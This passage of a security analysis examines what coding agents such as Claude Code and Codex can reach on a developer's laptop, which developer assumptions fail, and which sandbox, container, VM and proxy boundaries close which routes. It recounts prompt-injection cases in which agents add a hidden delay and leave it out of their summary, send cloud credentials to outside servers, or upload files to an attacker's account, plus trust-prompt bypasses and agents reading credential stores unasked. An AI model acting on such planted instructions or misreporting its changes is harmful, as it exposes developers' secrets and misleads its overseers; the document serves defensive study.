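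Once malicious code is running, it can also manipulate the coding agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated attack in which a library used an environment variable to detect that it was running under Codex. The library then wrote an instruction file that led Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and omit the change from its summary.

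OpenAI responded that this does not add significantly to the risk from a compromised dependency. That is probably right for theft of secrets, because the dependency could already read whatever Codex could. The argument is less convincing for code changes, which a developer may accept based on Codex's summary. It also doesn't apply to the attacks that Forever and Tenet tested, where the attacker starts with only text and needs the agent to turn it into running code.

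### Secrets taken from another program's environment

None of these incidents and tests involved a coding agent taking a secret from another program's environment variables and giving it to an outsider. There is no sign that anything from the March scan left the laptop. The cases in which Anthropic's models took credentials from process memory are a closer match, but they were internal, and Anthropic doesn't report that the credentials reached anyone outside.

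Malware has taken secrets from other programs without an agent's help. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes malicious npm code that reads secrets from another process's memory on Linux build servers. It also searches disks for SSH keys, .env files, and keys for Slack and several AI services.

There may be no known case simply because thieves have easier options. A `.env` file or an agent's saved login is in a predictable place and stays there when the program closes, whereas an `environ` file disappears with its process and may contain only desktop settings.

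Such a theft would also be hard to recognize afterwards. Few workstations record which programs open `environ` files. If someone used the example laptop's API token from an unfamiliar address, the service's log would show a valid token and that address, but not whether a program had read the token from the editor's environment, a shell startup script or an old session transcript.

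## What developers assume and where the assumptions fail

Nobody seems to have surveyed or interviewed developers about what they believe a coding agent can reach. The five assumptions below come from product texts, advice for new users and one developer's account, so it isn't known how many people hold them.

1. The agent touches only the project folder.
2. Approval prompts show everything the agent does.
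3. A secret in a running program's environment is out of the agent's reach.
4. Trusting a folder affects only that folder.
5. Each application protects its own session from other programs.

A developer who believed all five assumptions would see no reason to sign out of the cloud console before starting an agent, or to check which tokens the editor had inherited.

### "The agent touches only the project folder"

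Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for non-technical readers, says that when someone starts Claude Code in a folder, "by default Claude can only read files inside that folder." Pip Decks' *Things to Watch Out For* says Claude Code can't access files outside the project folder without the user noticing.

Guides like these may have got the idea from Anthropic. What appears to be a copy of Anthropic's early documentation states that Claude Code "can only access the folder where it was started". In 2025, Anthropic described a weaker rule that let Claude Code read files elsewhere but write only inside the folder, and still called this "a clear security boundary". Anthropic's more recent documentation acknowledges that the "boundary is a permission prompt". In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder. In auto mode, according to Anthropic,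 it reads files outside the folder without asking.

Auto mode lets a classifier decide whether an action is safe, instead of asking the developer each time. It became the default for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). For those users, Product Talk's sentence is now wrong even about ordinary file reads.

Even in manual mode, programs can read files without prompting the developer. The prompt covers only the file tools, which the harness gives the model for reading, searching and editing files. Git, npm and the project's own scripts open files without using those tools, and the harness reads its settings from the home directory before the developer types anything.

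In grith's March test, the Claude Code session read or wrote 7 files inside the project and 2,782 outside it. For Codex, grith counted 4 inside and 319 outside. Most of Claude Code's outside files were its own, so the totals are a poor measure of danger. They do show that "only the project folder" describes where an agent edits files, but not where it reads them.

Some of the outside files are more sensitive than plugins. In grith's *98% of What Claude Code Does, I Never See*, a developer at the company reviews 120 of their own Claude Code sessions, all run under grith's supervisor. The supervisor stopped and queued Claude Code's unrequested attempts to read locations that hold Amazon cloud logins, SSH keys and GnuPG private keys, as well as the .env file of a production project other than the one open.

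The post advertises the supervisor and omits details a reader would need to judge the finding: the number of such attempts, the tasks, and whether the model, the harness or a child process made them. It also claims that every operation held for review involved a credential store, but elsewhere it describes the queue as also holding writes outside the project and connections to new hosts. In the median session, 0.27% of operations were held. If the list of paths is accurate, the assumption about the project folder failed during one person's ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

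### "Approval prompts show everything it does"

Pip Decks assures readers that Claude Code can't run commands without showing the user the commands. Its companion page, *Security & Privacy Deep Dive*, adds that Claude Code shows the user what it is doing before acting.

Even in Manual mode, Claude Code can run some commands without approval. According to Anthropic, these commands only read, and they include `cat`, which prints a file's contents. The developer can usually see them in the session, but only after they have run. *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, describes an earlier list of these commands that was too broad, so someone could get Claude Code to read a file and send its contents over the network without an approval prompt.

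A prompt also shows a command, which is a poor guide to what the command will open. A developer who approves `npm test` sees only those two words, but the processes it starts may read the npm login token, the git settings and whatever the test suite loads. grith calls this a gap between tool calls, which both agents display, and system calls, which neither displays. Its later startup trace gives an extreme case. While Codex produced the single word "ok", grith recorded 111 new processes and 121 events in which a program began listening on a socket, which is more than any approval prompt could usefully describe.

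People already don't read the short prompts very closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data, but that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention because most requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic ran a more informative test. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The human figure could be too low, because testers may click through prompts faster than people whose own keys are at risk, and because Anthropic used the comparison to justify changing the default. But developers would have to be many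 times more careful than these testers for the premise to hold.

Hyrax also cites a finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently do read when asked whether the agent has understood the job. A request to run one more shell command gives them much less to judge.

The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, about one in nine. A developer who sees no prompts in auto mode can conclude only that the classifier flagged nothing, whereas in Manual mode they could conclude that the model had requested nothing outside the allowed set.

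### "A secret in a program's environment is out of reach"

Developers who worry about secrets usually start with the .env file. On his blog eve.gd, Martin Paul Eve describes a colleague who used Claude through Cursor and told the agent in the project's AGENTS.md not to read .env. The agent read the file anyway. The instruction was text in the model's context, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

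Infisical's *Your AI Coding Agent Is Reading Your .env File* recommends a popular remedy, which is to delete the .env file and pass its contents to the application as environment variables. Infisical sells a secrets store with a command-line tool that logs in to the store, fetches the secrets the application needs and starts the application as a child process with them in its environment. According to Infisical, an agent can read every file in the project but "doesn't have direct access to the environment variables of a running process". It concludes that the change removes the agent's access path entirely.

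This is wrong on Linux. Infisical's tool puts the secrets in the application's starting environment, which the kernel normally lets the same user's other programs read. If the developer on the example laptop deletes .env and starts a web server this way, the agent in the other terminal can read the server's `environ` file for as long as the server runs. The Claude Code session in grith's March test opened such files.

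Infisical also describes the secrets as scoped to a single process. But its first example starts a development server through npm, which starts further processes, and each normally inherits a copy of the secrets.

Switching from .env to Infisical's method puts secrets in the application's own `environ` file, which doesn't contain them when a library loads them from .env after startup. An application could avoid this by fetching its own secrets after startup, but that would require new code, while Infisical's method requires only a one-line change.

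The agent may not need to read another program's environment to get its secrets. If a secrets manager stores the developer's login, an agent that runs the same command as the developer gets the same secrets. One of Infisical's three example commands fetches the production secrets.

Infisical's advice still has some value. An agent that searches a project for the word "database" will accidentally find a .env file, but is much less likely to find an `environ` file. The secrets also disappear from the laptop when the application stops, and an infostealer that copies files finds less to take. These benefits would support a claim that such a tool makes accidental exposure rarer.

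Eve chose a different product for himself. It presents a virtual .env file that never exists on disk, and he must touch a hardware key to approve each attempt to open it. He can refuse when the agent is only browsing the folder. He admits he might be confused if the agent started the application and the application then asked for the file. He also writes, "I cannot tell whether we are being overly cautious or underly careful."

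### "Trusting a folder affects only that folder"

Claude Code used to ask developers in a new directory, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), choosing "Yes, proceed" allowed Claude Code to execute files in the folder without further confirmation. The prompt reads like a question about the files, and the warning did not properly say that the answer granted this permission. The advisory rates the problem 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.87 by rewriting the warning, and the advisory mentions no change to the permission itself.

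Code from the folder runs under the developer's user ID, like the developer's other programs. The answer to the trust prompt therefore determines whether a stranger's code can reach the browser's cookies and the editor's token, which may be more valuable than anything in the folder.

The prompt helps only if it appears before anything in the folder runs. Several flaws in Claude Code broke that order. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug that let a project's code run before the developer had answered. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), a routine check of the package manager Yarn's version could have the same result. GitLab also lists a case in which a repository's settings file could make Claude Code skip the prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes a flaw from April 2026 that let a malicious repository pass for a folder the developer had already trusted.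 Anthropic's updates address these flaws.

Vendors sometimes treat the answer as broad consent. In October 2026, Forever Security, the company behind the Downloads folder tests, published a study of the browsers built into five coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that the company found a way to break out of all five. Each vendor had relaxed its browser's restrictions so that the agent could preview a local project or read what a tab shows.

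In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a page stored in the project could read the rest of the disk. The test project looked like an ordinary financial report. When the developer asks the assistant to set it up as the README describes, the assistant offers a link to the page. The developer clicks it and sees nothing happen. On Forever's machine, the page collected SSH keys, .env files and npm tokens and sent them out. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

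Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports and cited the trust prompt, presumably because a trusted project can already run code with the developer's access, so a page that reads the disk adds no new access. This reasoning is consistent if "trust" means permission to run code. But Claude Desktop and VS Code both had a check meant to confine local pages to the project folder, and the attack worked because the check missed part of what a page can start. If trusting a project gave its pages access to the whole disk, the check would have been pointless. Anthropic also accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. The press account doesn't explain why Anthropic treated the two reports differently.

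Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, argues that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user", because an agent is unusable in an untrusted folder and everyone therefore clicks "Trust". That slightly overstates the problem, since the prompt can still stop someone who has downloaded a strange repository and only wants to look at it. But a developer who wants an agent to work on the repository has no real choice, and has to answer before the agent has read any files.

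### "Each application protects its own session"

The fifth assumption is that the browser, the keyring and the password manager keep out every other program. Some of them do have safeguards against other programs, but their makers promise much less in their written threat models than a developer might suppose.

Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* puts attacks by software with the user's own privileges outside Chrome's threat model, on the grounds that no application can defend against them. Such software can change configuration files, alter programs, and read any data the account owns and email it away. This holds for remote attackers too, because code running under the user's account "can do anything you can do". Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* takes a similar position for Edge, and Microsoft doesn't pay rewards for reports of attacks by other software running alongside the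 browser.

Google has nevertheless spent years making cookies harder to steal from Chrome by adding encryption and device binding. The FAQ explains why these measures don't guarantee protection.

The Chromium project invites reports of web pages with hidden instructions that make Chrome's own AI features leak data or do harm. If the same page misled a separate coding agent into copying Chrome's cookie database, that would be a local attack by the FAQ's reasoning and outside Chrome's responsibility, even though the user would lose the same login in both cases.

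GNOME's keyring developers call it "security theater" to pretend that one application can keep information from another in the same session, and they made avoiding such pretences a project goal.

GNOME's documentation hasn't always matched how the keyring behaves. An older overview for developers, preserved in a CentOS code archive, says each keyring item has an access control list that determines which applications may use it. A programmer who relied on that page could reasonably have stored a token in the keyring and believed that other programs couldn't access it.

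Red Hat reports that GNOME disputes the reported flaw in its keyring because, under GNOME's security model, users are responsible for keeping untrusted applications away from the session bus. By that standard, a developer who starts a coding agent in a desktop terminal has declared it trusted, probably without knowing there was a decision to make.

The password manager 1Password promises the most protection of the four. Barker (2024), in *How 1Password protects information on your devices (and when it can't)*, concedes that no mainstream tool can protect secrets on a device where an attacker has administrator or system-level access. She claims that on macOS, and on Linux with Wayland, 1Password can stop malware with only the user's permissions from stealing secrets from the open, unlocked app. On Windows, she says, users also need anti-malware software to stop one program from debugging another.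 The company excludes many local threats from its threat model and often rejects reports about them, but it accepts some reports when it can add a protection without hurting users.

The company is more cautious elsewhere. Its security white paper, which staff quoted on the 1Password community forum, states that malware able to inspect memory can extract secrets from the unlocked app. That doesn't strictly contradict Barker, because she claims that the app and the operating system together keep ordinary malware from gaining that access.

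The most relevant of these texts covers 1Password for Claude. The agent asks for a login, the user approves the request in the desktop app, and 1Password fills in the password, so the password never enters the model's context. But 1Password lists an attacker with "same-user code execution" among the accepted risks, since such an attacker can interfere with the protections. A coding agent on the same Mac runs code as the same user, though it would become that attacker only if it turned hostile or took instructions from someone hostile. 1Password also leaves it to the agent's maker to control what the agent does on a website after signing in.

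For Windows, the nearest equivalent is Microsoft's list of security boundaries that it intends to repair when someone finds a way through them. The list, last revised in May 2026, includes a boundary between users and another between processes, under which an "unauthorized" process can't access another's code or data. Microsoft doesn't define "unauthorized", but Windows gives users access to their own ordinary processes by default, so an agent running as the developer probably counts as authorized. Microsoft also states that anything not on the list isn't a boundary, and the list has none between two ordinary desktop programs of one user. It does include one around apps in a special kind of sandbox, which an agent in an ordinary terminal doesn't have.

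The browser's makers rely on the operating system, Microsoft separates users and sandboxes, and GNOME expects people to run only programs they trust. Anthropic likewise told Silverfort that it trusts processes run by the same user. Each position is defensible, but they all assume that the user's own programs act in the user's interest, and none of these developers checks whether they do.

### Hasn't every program always been able to do this?

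A skeptical developer could fairly answer that editors, build tools and games have run with the user's full access for decades, and that most people have come to no harm. In 2010, a poster on a GNOME mailing list told someone worried about the keyring that desktop applications "all run with the same credentials". A 2013 GNOME list message says that the keyring "does not protect you from your own user session" and suggests waiting until desktops can separate applications before designing a better model.

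People tried to change this long before coding agents existed. In *Application Confinement (Gnome-Keyring)*, Deslauriers (2012) proposed that Ubuntu find a way to keep an ordinary installed application out of the keyring, or limit it to one key. Ubuntu accepted the proposal for its next release, but the project's tracker lists it as not started.

The objection is correct about access. The kernel gives an agent no power that a text editor lacks, and grith itself describes each operation in the March trace as defensible. Because other programs have the same access, removing the agent would not make the laptop safe.

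The usual reply is that an agent uses the access differently. The *Threat model* for claude-sandbox, a tool that isolates Claude Code inside a development container, defines the adversary as "input the developer did not write" rather than the developer. Such input could be a hostile file or tool result that steers the agent's tools. An agent also chooses its actions as it goes and sends what it reads to a model provider.

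The fairest comparison is with an npm install script, because that is also a stranger's work running with the developer's access. A hostile script in a package installed on the example laptop would have the same access as the agent and would not depend on a model's output. So for deliberate theft, the install script is at least as dangerous as the agent, and the reply is wrong if it means that agents have made the laptop newly vulnerable to strangers.

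Coding agents change which strangers can attack a developer. An attacker who relies on an install script has to publish a package and get it into the project. With an agent, the attacker may only have to write text where the agent will read it, in an error report or an instruction file that a website saved to Downloads. Far more people can do that, and text doesn't go through the checks that registries and companies have built for packages.

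An install script is also easier to check than an agent because it exists before it runs, though this advantage is smaller than it first appears. A security company can examine the script, a project can pin the exact version it has reviewed, and when one victim discovers a theft, everyone else can remove the same package. With an agent there is no finished program to examine, and two people who give it the same task may see it open different files. But a script can download further instructions after it starts, and the npm release of codexui-android contained code that the public source did not, so anyone who reviewed only the public source would have missed it. Agents also leave a transcript, which most install scripts don't.

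A coding agent differs most clearly from an ordinary install script in what it sends to the model provider. A non-malicious install script that opens a file containing a password normally doesn't send the password anywhere. If an equally harmless agent prints the same file while looking for a bug, the password goes to the company that provides the model, unless the model runs locally. This can happen without an attacker or a malfunction, and developers have rarely had to consider it with ordinary command-line tools.

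In practice the two risks occur together, because agents install packages. A developer who approves an agent's `npm install` accepts both the old risk and the new one. Limits meant to contain the agent must also cover the scripts it starts.

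## Which boundaries separate an agent from other programs

A boundary restricts only the processes inside it. If a harness sandboxes each shell command, the sandbox also covers any install scripts the command starts, but the harness itself runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. If the developer starts the whole harness in a container, the container restricts the harness too.

On the example laptop, an unconfined agent has five possible routes to other programs' secrets: their starting environments, their memory, the files where they save logins, the sockets of the session bus and ssh-agent, and control of the signed-in browser. Most boundaries close only some of these routes.

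### Filtering the agent's own environment

A developer can start the agent, or have the agent start its commands, with fewer environment variables. This prevents the agent from inheriting values such as a token exported in the same terminal. The agent can still read the editor's token, because the editor is a separate process with its own copy.

The commands that Codex runs inherit variables from the developer's shell, and a configuration block named `shell_environment_policy` controls which ones (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*). Vaughan thinks most developers leave it at the default without knowing what the default does.

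Claude Code has two settings that remove credentials from the environment variables of programs it starts. `sandbox.credentials` removes the variables that the developer lists, but only from sandboxed commands, and the list is empty by default. `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes everything that Claude Code recognizes as a credential from shell commands, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session). According to Anthropic, it also removes credentials embedded in package registry addresses, which a filter on variable names would miss.

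Claude Code itself keeps these credentials because it needs some of them to reach the model. A shell command that no longer has a variable could therefore look for it in Claude Code's `environ` file. On Linux, the second setting prevents this by giving shell commands their own process list. Anthropic mentions the separate list only for shell commands, so a hook or an MCP server may still be able to read Claude Code's environment.

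Shell startup scripts can undo a filter on environment variables. If a profile script exports a token, the login shell that Codex starts before running a command may restore the token after Codex has filtered it out. Codex can also save a snapshot of the developer's shell setup for later commands, and users have reported that these snapshots contain exported variables in plain text. A readable copy of the token would then remain in the home directory despite the filter.

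### File deny rules

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model's defenses had no sign of an attack to detect. Blocking either access to the credentials file or the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft.

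Claude Code has two kinds of file rule, which cover different processes. A `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings stops sandboxed commands from reading a path, but it doesn't apply to the built-in Read tool. A Read deny rule in the permission settings applies to that tool, and Anthropic says Claude Code also merges permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. A developer who wants to protect the browser's profile directory therefore needs both a Read deny rule and the sandbox turned on, because a test script could still open the directory with the sandbox off.

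On Linux, the sandbox makes a denied path appear not to exist. A command that tries to print a denied file gets "No such file or directory" instead of a permission error, according to *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the Apache Magpie software project. A cloud tool might then report that nobody has logged in, which could confuse a developer who has forgotten the sandbox rule.

Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so the developer has to name the SSH keys, the browser and chat client profiles, the agents' own login files and any .env file that the task doesn't need. A newer setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, blocks sandboxed commands from reading the whole home directory and other places that hold user files, with some exceptions. This is safer because nobody has to remember where the chat client keeps its session, but tools that keep their settings in the home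 directory may stop working.

### PID namespaces and hidepid

A PID namespace gives a group of processes its own process list. Programs inside have no process ID for an editor running outside, so they can't attach a debugger to it. The sandbox must also mount a fresh `/proc`, since the old one would still list every process on the laptop. With both in place, programs inside can't open the `environ` and `mem` files of programs outside.

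A PID namespace does not restrict access to files or sockets, so an agent inside one could still copy Firefox's cookie database or request the mail password from the keyring.

Mounting /proc with the hidepid option, a simpler measure that administrators sometimes suggest, doesn't hide the editor's /proc directory from the agent on the example laptop. The option hides the directories of other users' processes, which is useful on a shared server, but here the editor and the agent both run as user 1000. Its `ptraceable` value shows a program only the processes it may inspect under the ptrace access check, and the agent passes that check for the editor in READ mode.

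### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Both products can run commands in an operating-system sandbox. The table shows each product's default behavior, which the developer or an administrator can change.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the sandbox on? | No | Yes, in the default permissions mode |
| What runs inside it? | Shell commands and their child processes | Shell commands and their child processes |
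| Which files can commands read? | Nearly all the user's files | Nearly all the user's files |
| Where can commands write? | The project folder and a temporary directory | Typically the project folder |
| What can they reach on the network? | Hosts that the developer or a classifier approves | Nothing |
| Does it hide other processes on Linux? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it work on Windows without a Linux layer? | No | Yes |

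On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap, a program that builds sandboxes out of kernel namespaces. According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox has its own user and PID namespaces and a fresh /proc. Upsun, a hosting company, lists the same namespaces for the package that Claude Code's sandbox runs on.

Each product has an option to skip mounting a fresh /proc, for use in containers that forbid it. Anthropic warns that its option exposes process information. Other programs' environment variables should stay unreadable even then, because the ptrace access check denies access when the caller and target are in different user namespaces. But process names and command lines would be visible, and command lines sometimes contain passwords.

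According to OpenAI, Codex has used bubblewrap by default since version 0.115.0. The version grith traced in March, 0.113.0, predates that change. The version difference doesn't explain why the trace showed no environment files for Codex, because strace would have recorded even refused attempts to open them.

If the March scan happened at startup, as grith says, Claude Code's sandbox would not have prevented it. Anthropic states that the sandbox covers only shell commands. The harness, its built-in file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. To confine those, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox package. A scan would then find only the processes in that environment.

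Microsoft (2026) found that the Read tool could expose secrets in automated GitHub workflows because it ran outside the isolation around shell commands. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.128 by blocking the tool from reading sensitive /proc files.

**Files.** Both sandboxes limit writing much more than reading. Codex makes the entire disk readable, then makes the project folder writable (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*). On the example laptop, a sandboxed command could read Firefox's cookies but couldn't change the browser's settings. With the network off, the command couldn't send the cookies anywhere itself, but if it printed them, they would enter the model's context.

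Making a disk read-only doesn't stop a program from connecting to a socket on it. To keep sandboxed commands away from Unix sockets, such as those of ssh-agent and the session bus, Claude Code relies on a seccomp filter, which makes the kernel refuse chosen system calls. Anthropic lists this filter as optional, and the sandbox starts without it, so a developer who has turned on the sandbox but not installed the filter may have left the keyring open to every command. OpenAI documents a similar block for Codex when traffic goes through a managed proxy. A company using Codex in another mode would need to test whether commands can reach the bus.

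On a Mac, both products use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, which has no PID namespaces. Anthropic's description of its Mac sandbox covers files and network connections but doesn't promise to hide other programs' environments. A company can test whether they are hidden by starting a program with a fake token in its environment and looking for the token from a sandboxed command. The Mac sandbox does block Apple Events, the messages programs use to control each other, so a command can't use them to operate the signed-in browser.

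Commands can also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may request a retry outside it. In Manual mode the developer normally has to approve the retry, and in auto mode a classifier decides. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators can prevent the retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, and can stop Claude Code from running without bubblewrap by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true.

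### A separate user account

The developer could create a second account, with user ID 1001, and run the agent there. This fits the original Unix threat model, because the agent becomes another user of the machine.

If the agent runs as a separate user, the ptrace access check fails at the ID rule, so the agent can't read the environment or memory of any program that runs as user 1000. Ordinary file permissions protect the browser profile and SSH keys if the developer's home directory is private. Many current distributions make it private, but the developer should check. The session bus and ssh-agent normally refuse connections from other users. Command lines remain visible to everyone by default, but hidepid can hide them from the agent because the developer's programs belong to a different user.

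Running the agent under a separate user account protects the developer's other programs without a container, but it is awkward in daily use. Both accounts need access to the project, so the developer has to set up a shared group and keep its permissions correct. Git may refuse to work in a folder owned by another account until the developer marks it as safe. Some people also let the agent's account open windows on their screen, which under X11 lets the agent read what they type.

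Neither Claude Code nor Codex sets up a dedicated account on Linux. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* describes an early Windows version of Anthropic's sandbox package that uses a dedicated local account.

### Containers

A container has its own view of the disk, the process list and the network. An agent in a container can't list the laptop's browser or editor processes, and it can't reach those programs' files, the session bus or ssh-agent unless the developer mounts them into the container.

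A sandbox doesn't protect what the developer puts inside it from the agent. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* says that code from an agent "can access the files, credentials, and network available to its environment." A common mistake is to mount the home directory so that git and cloud tools work, which restores the agent's access to nearly everything on the disk. Mounting the Docker socket is worse, because a program that can use it can start a new container with access to the whole machine.

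Processes inside a container can also read one another's environments. GitHub makes a firewall that runs a coding agent in a container and limits which hosts it can reach. GitHub's *[isolation] [ENV-ISOLATION] Same-UID /proc environ exposes token-like pre-exec environment material* reports the results of an automated test in April 2026 that used Codex to look for weaknesses in this firewall. The test found a variable named AWF_ONE_SHOT_TOKENS in the `environ` files of several processes with the same user ID. It recorded only the names and lengths of variables.

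In one control, a program started with an empty environment didn't have the variable. In the other, a program started with a marker in its environment and then erased its variables, but a neighboring process could still read the marker. Both results match the kernel's rules.

The machine-written report calls the variable "token-like", which may be too strong. The variable appears to be a setting that lists the names of tokens to protect, in which case the test found no usable secret. The test still shows that a real token would have been readable if some process in the container had started with one.

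Nothing in the report suggests that the agent could see outside the container. GitHub's *Propose file I/O interception to protect /proc/PID/task/TID/environ* (2026) states that no process inside can read the host's /proc. So the container separated the agent from the host, as intended, but not from the other processes inside it. If a developer moves both the agent and a web server into one container, and gives the server a production password through its environment, the agent can again read that password. Running them in separate containers would avoid this, as long as the containers don't share a process list.

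Containers also share the laptop's kernel. A serious kernel flaw, such as the nine-year-old one in the ptrace code, could let a program cross the container boundary. Anthropic suggests gVisor for work with untrusted content. gVisor handles most of a container's system calls itself, so fewer reach the laptop's kernel.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine also has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly give access to the laptop. Anthropic chose this design for Cowork because most of its users aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge shell commands. The virtual machine contains the folder the user selected and the user's .claude folder. Credentials stay in the Mac's Keychain, and the virtual machine gets its own token, which works for one session.

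Cowork's harness at first ran inside a virtual machine, so any failure while the virtual machine started made the product unusable. Anthropic has since moved the harness to the host and kept command execution inside the virtual machine. It judges the effect on security to be minimal, which seems fair for the commands themselves.

The second change matters more to someone worried about other programs. Local MCP servers now run on the host too, partly because some need to communicate with programs there. Such a server has the same access as any other software the user installs. Cowork can also operate the user's real browser through its extension, and the virtual machine doesn't limit what the agent does in the browser.

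Even with a sound virtual machine, an attacker can take data out through a permitted address. Cowork has to allow connections to Anthropic's own service. In one case reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its list. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the virtual machine's own token. The virtual machine limited the loss to the shared folder. Without it, Claude could have followed the same instructions to reach the browser's profile as well.

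Researchers have also reported an escape from Cowork's virtual machine, so a company shouldn't treat even this boundary as absolute.

Virtual machines limit what security software can monitor. Programs that check a laptop for attacks can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs that an administrator can collect afterwards, but a company that depends on live alerts would get none for what the agent does inside the virtual machine.

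### System-call supervision

In principle, a supervisor that checks each system call, such as grith's, covers every route that involves opening a file or connecting to a socket, including `environ` files. It covers the harness as well as the commands the harness runs, and it can let one of the developer's programs read a file while blocking another program from reading it.

The supervisor has to infer what an operation means from very little information. It can see that a program connected to the session bus, but programs use the same connection to show a notification and to request a password. Git legitimately uses ssh-agent during a push, and the system call looks much the same when a misdirected coding agent uses it to log in to a server. The supervisor also needs a way to handle file operations that a program queues through io_uring.

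The uncertain cases go to a person. The accounts of this method in use come from grith, which sells it.

### Credentials held by an outside proxy

The boundaries described so far keep secrets away from the agent, but some tasks need a secret. For example, the agent needs a GitHub login to push a branch to GitHub. A proxy outside the agent's boundary can hold the login and add it to outgoing requests. The agent can then use the login without having a copy, much as it uses an SSH key through ssh-agent.

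Claude Code's credentials setting can hide real tokens from sandboxed commands. In "mask" mode, a command receives a placeholder instead of the real token. When the command sends a request, the sandbox's proxy swaps in the real token if the host is permitted. If the placeholder ends up in a log or in the model's context, nobody can use it to log in.

Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic to find the placeholder. Anthropic says the proxy sends a token's real value to any host on the allowed list unless the developer names particular hosts for that token. Amazon's cloud tools sign each request with their secret key, so the proxy has to sign the request again, and it can't do that for some kinds of upload. On a Mac, Claude Code can't mask credential files and blocks them instead.

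A proxy can also check what the agent does with the login. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the cloud version of Claude Code, in which git holds only a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. Before adding the real GitHub token, the proxy checks the request, for example that it pushes to the configured branch. GitHub's own system for agents includes a similar proxy to keep the agent's login tokens separate.

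The agent may still misuse the access that the proxy gives it. If the proxy accepts any request to GitHub, a misdirected agent can delete a repository without seeing the token. The proxy also protects only the credentials that pass through it, so the browser's cookies and the editor's token are as exposed as before.

### What the boundaries cost

The strongest argument for a sandbox in daily use is that the harness can show fewer permission prompts. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts with its sandbox in internal use. That figure measures convenience, not attacks prevented, but people who see fewer prompts may read the remaining ones more carefully. The sandbox also still restricts a harmful command that a developer approves without reading, unless they approve running it outside the sandbox.

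Developers often need something that the sandbox blocks. Docker and most database clients don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and on a Mac, git can't push over SSH. The documented fix is usually to list the command as an exception, which lets it run with the developer's full access. Anthropic warns that an exception for docker covers everything docker can do. If the exception is for a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. After a few months of adding such exceptions, the sandbox could confine very little while still appearing to be active.

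Giving the agent its own credential, limited to one repository or test database and easy to revoke, is often better than mounting the developer's SSH directory. It takes more time, though, and some services don't offer such narrow tokens.

Sandbox support also differs by operating system. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so an administrator has to add an exception. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside WSL2, the Linux layer. Codex has a native Windows sandbox, but on a team that uses Linux, macOS and Windows, the same settings will still give different protection on different laptops.

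### Which routes each boundary closes

The table covers boundaries on Linux that work as intended. "No change" means the agent has the same access as it would without the boundary. Yama already prevents an agent from accessing the memory of programs it didn't start, so the memory column matters mostly on machines where Yama is off.

| Boundary | Other programs' environments | Their memory | Saved logins in files | Session bus and key sockets | Signed-in browser |
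| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered environment | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| File deny rules | No change | No change | Closed for listed paths | No change | No change |
| hidepid, same account | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| PID namespace with a fresh /proc | Closed | Closed | No change | No change | No change |
| Claude Code's sandbox, for shell commands | Closed | Closed | Readable unless denied | Closed only with the socket filter | Open through browser tools |
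| Separate account | Closed | Closed | Closed if the home directory is private | Closed | Closed unless the accounts share a display |
| Container | Closed | Closed | Closed unless mounted | Closed unless mounted | Closed unless the developer connects it |
| Virtual machine | Closed | Closed | Closed unless shared | Closed unless forwarded | Closed unless the developer connects it |
| System-call supervision | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Can refuse the connection, but can't easily judge its purpose | Hard to judge from system calls |
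| Outside credential proxy | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Filtering and the outside proxy have no effect in any column because they protect the agent's own credentials, and the columns are about other programs.

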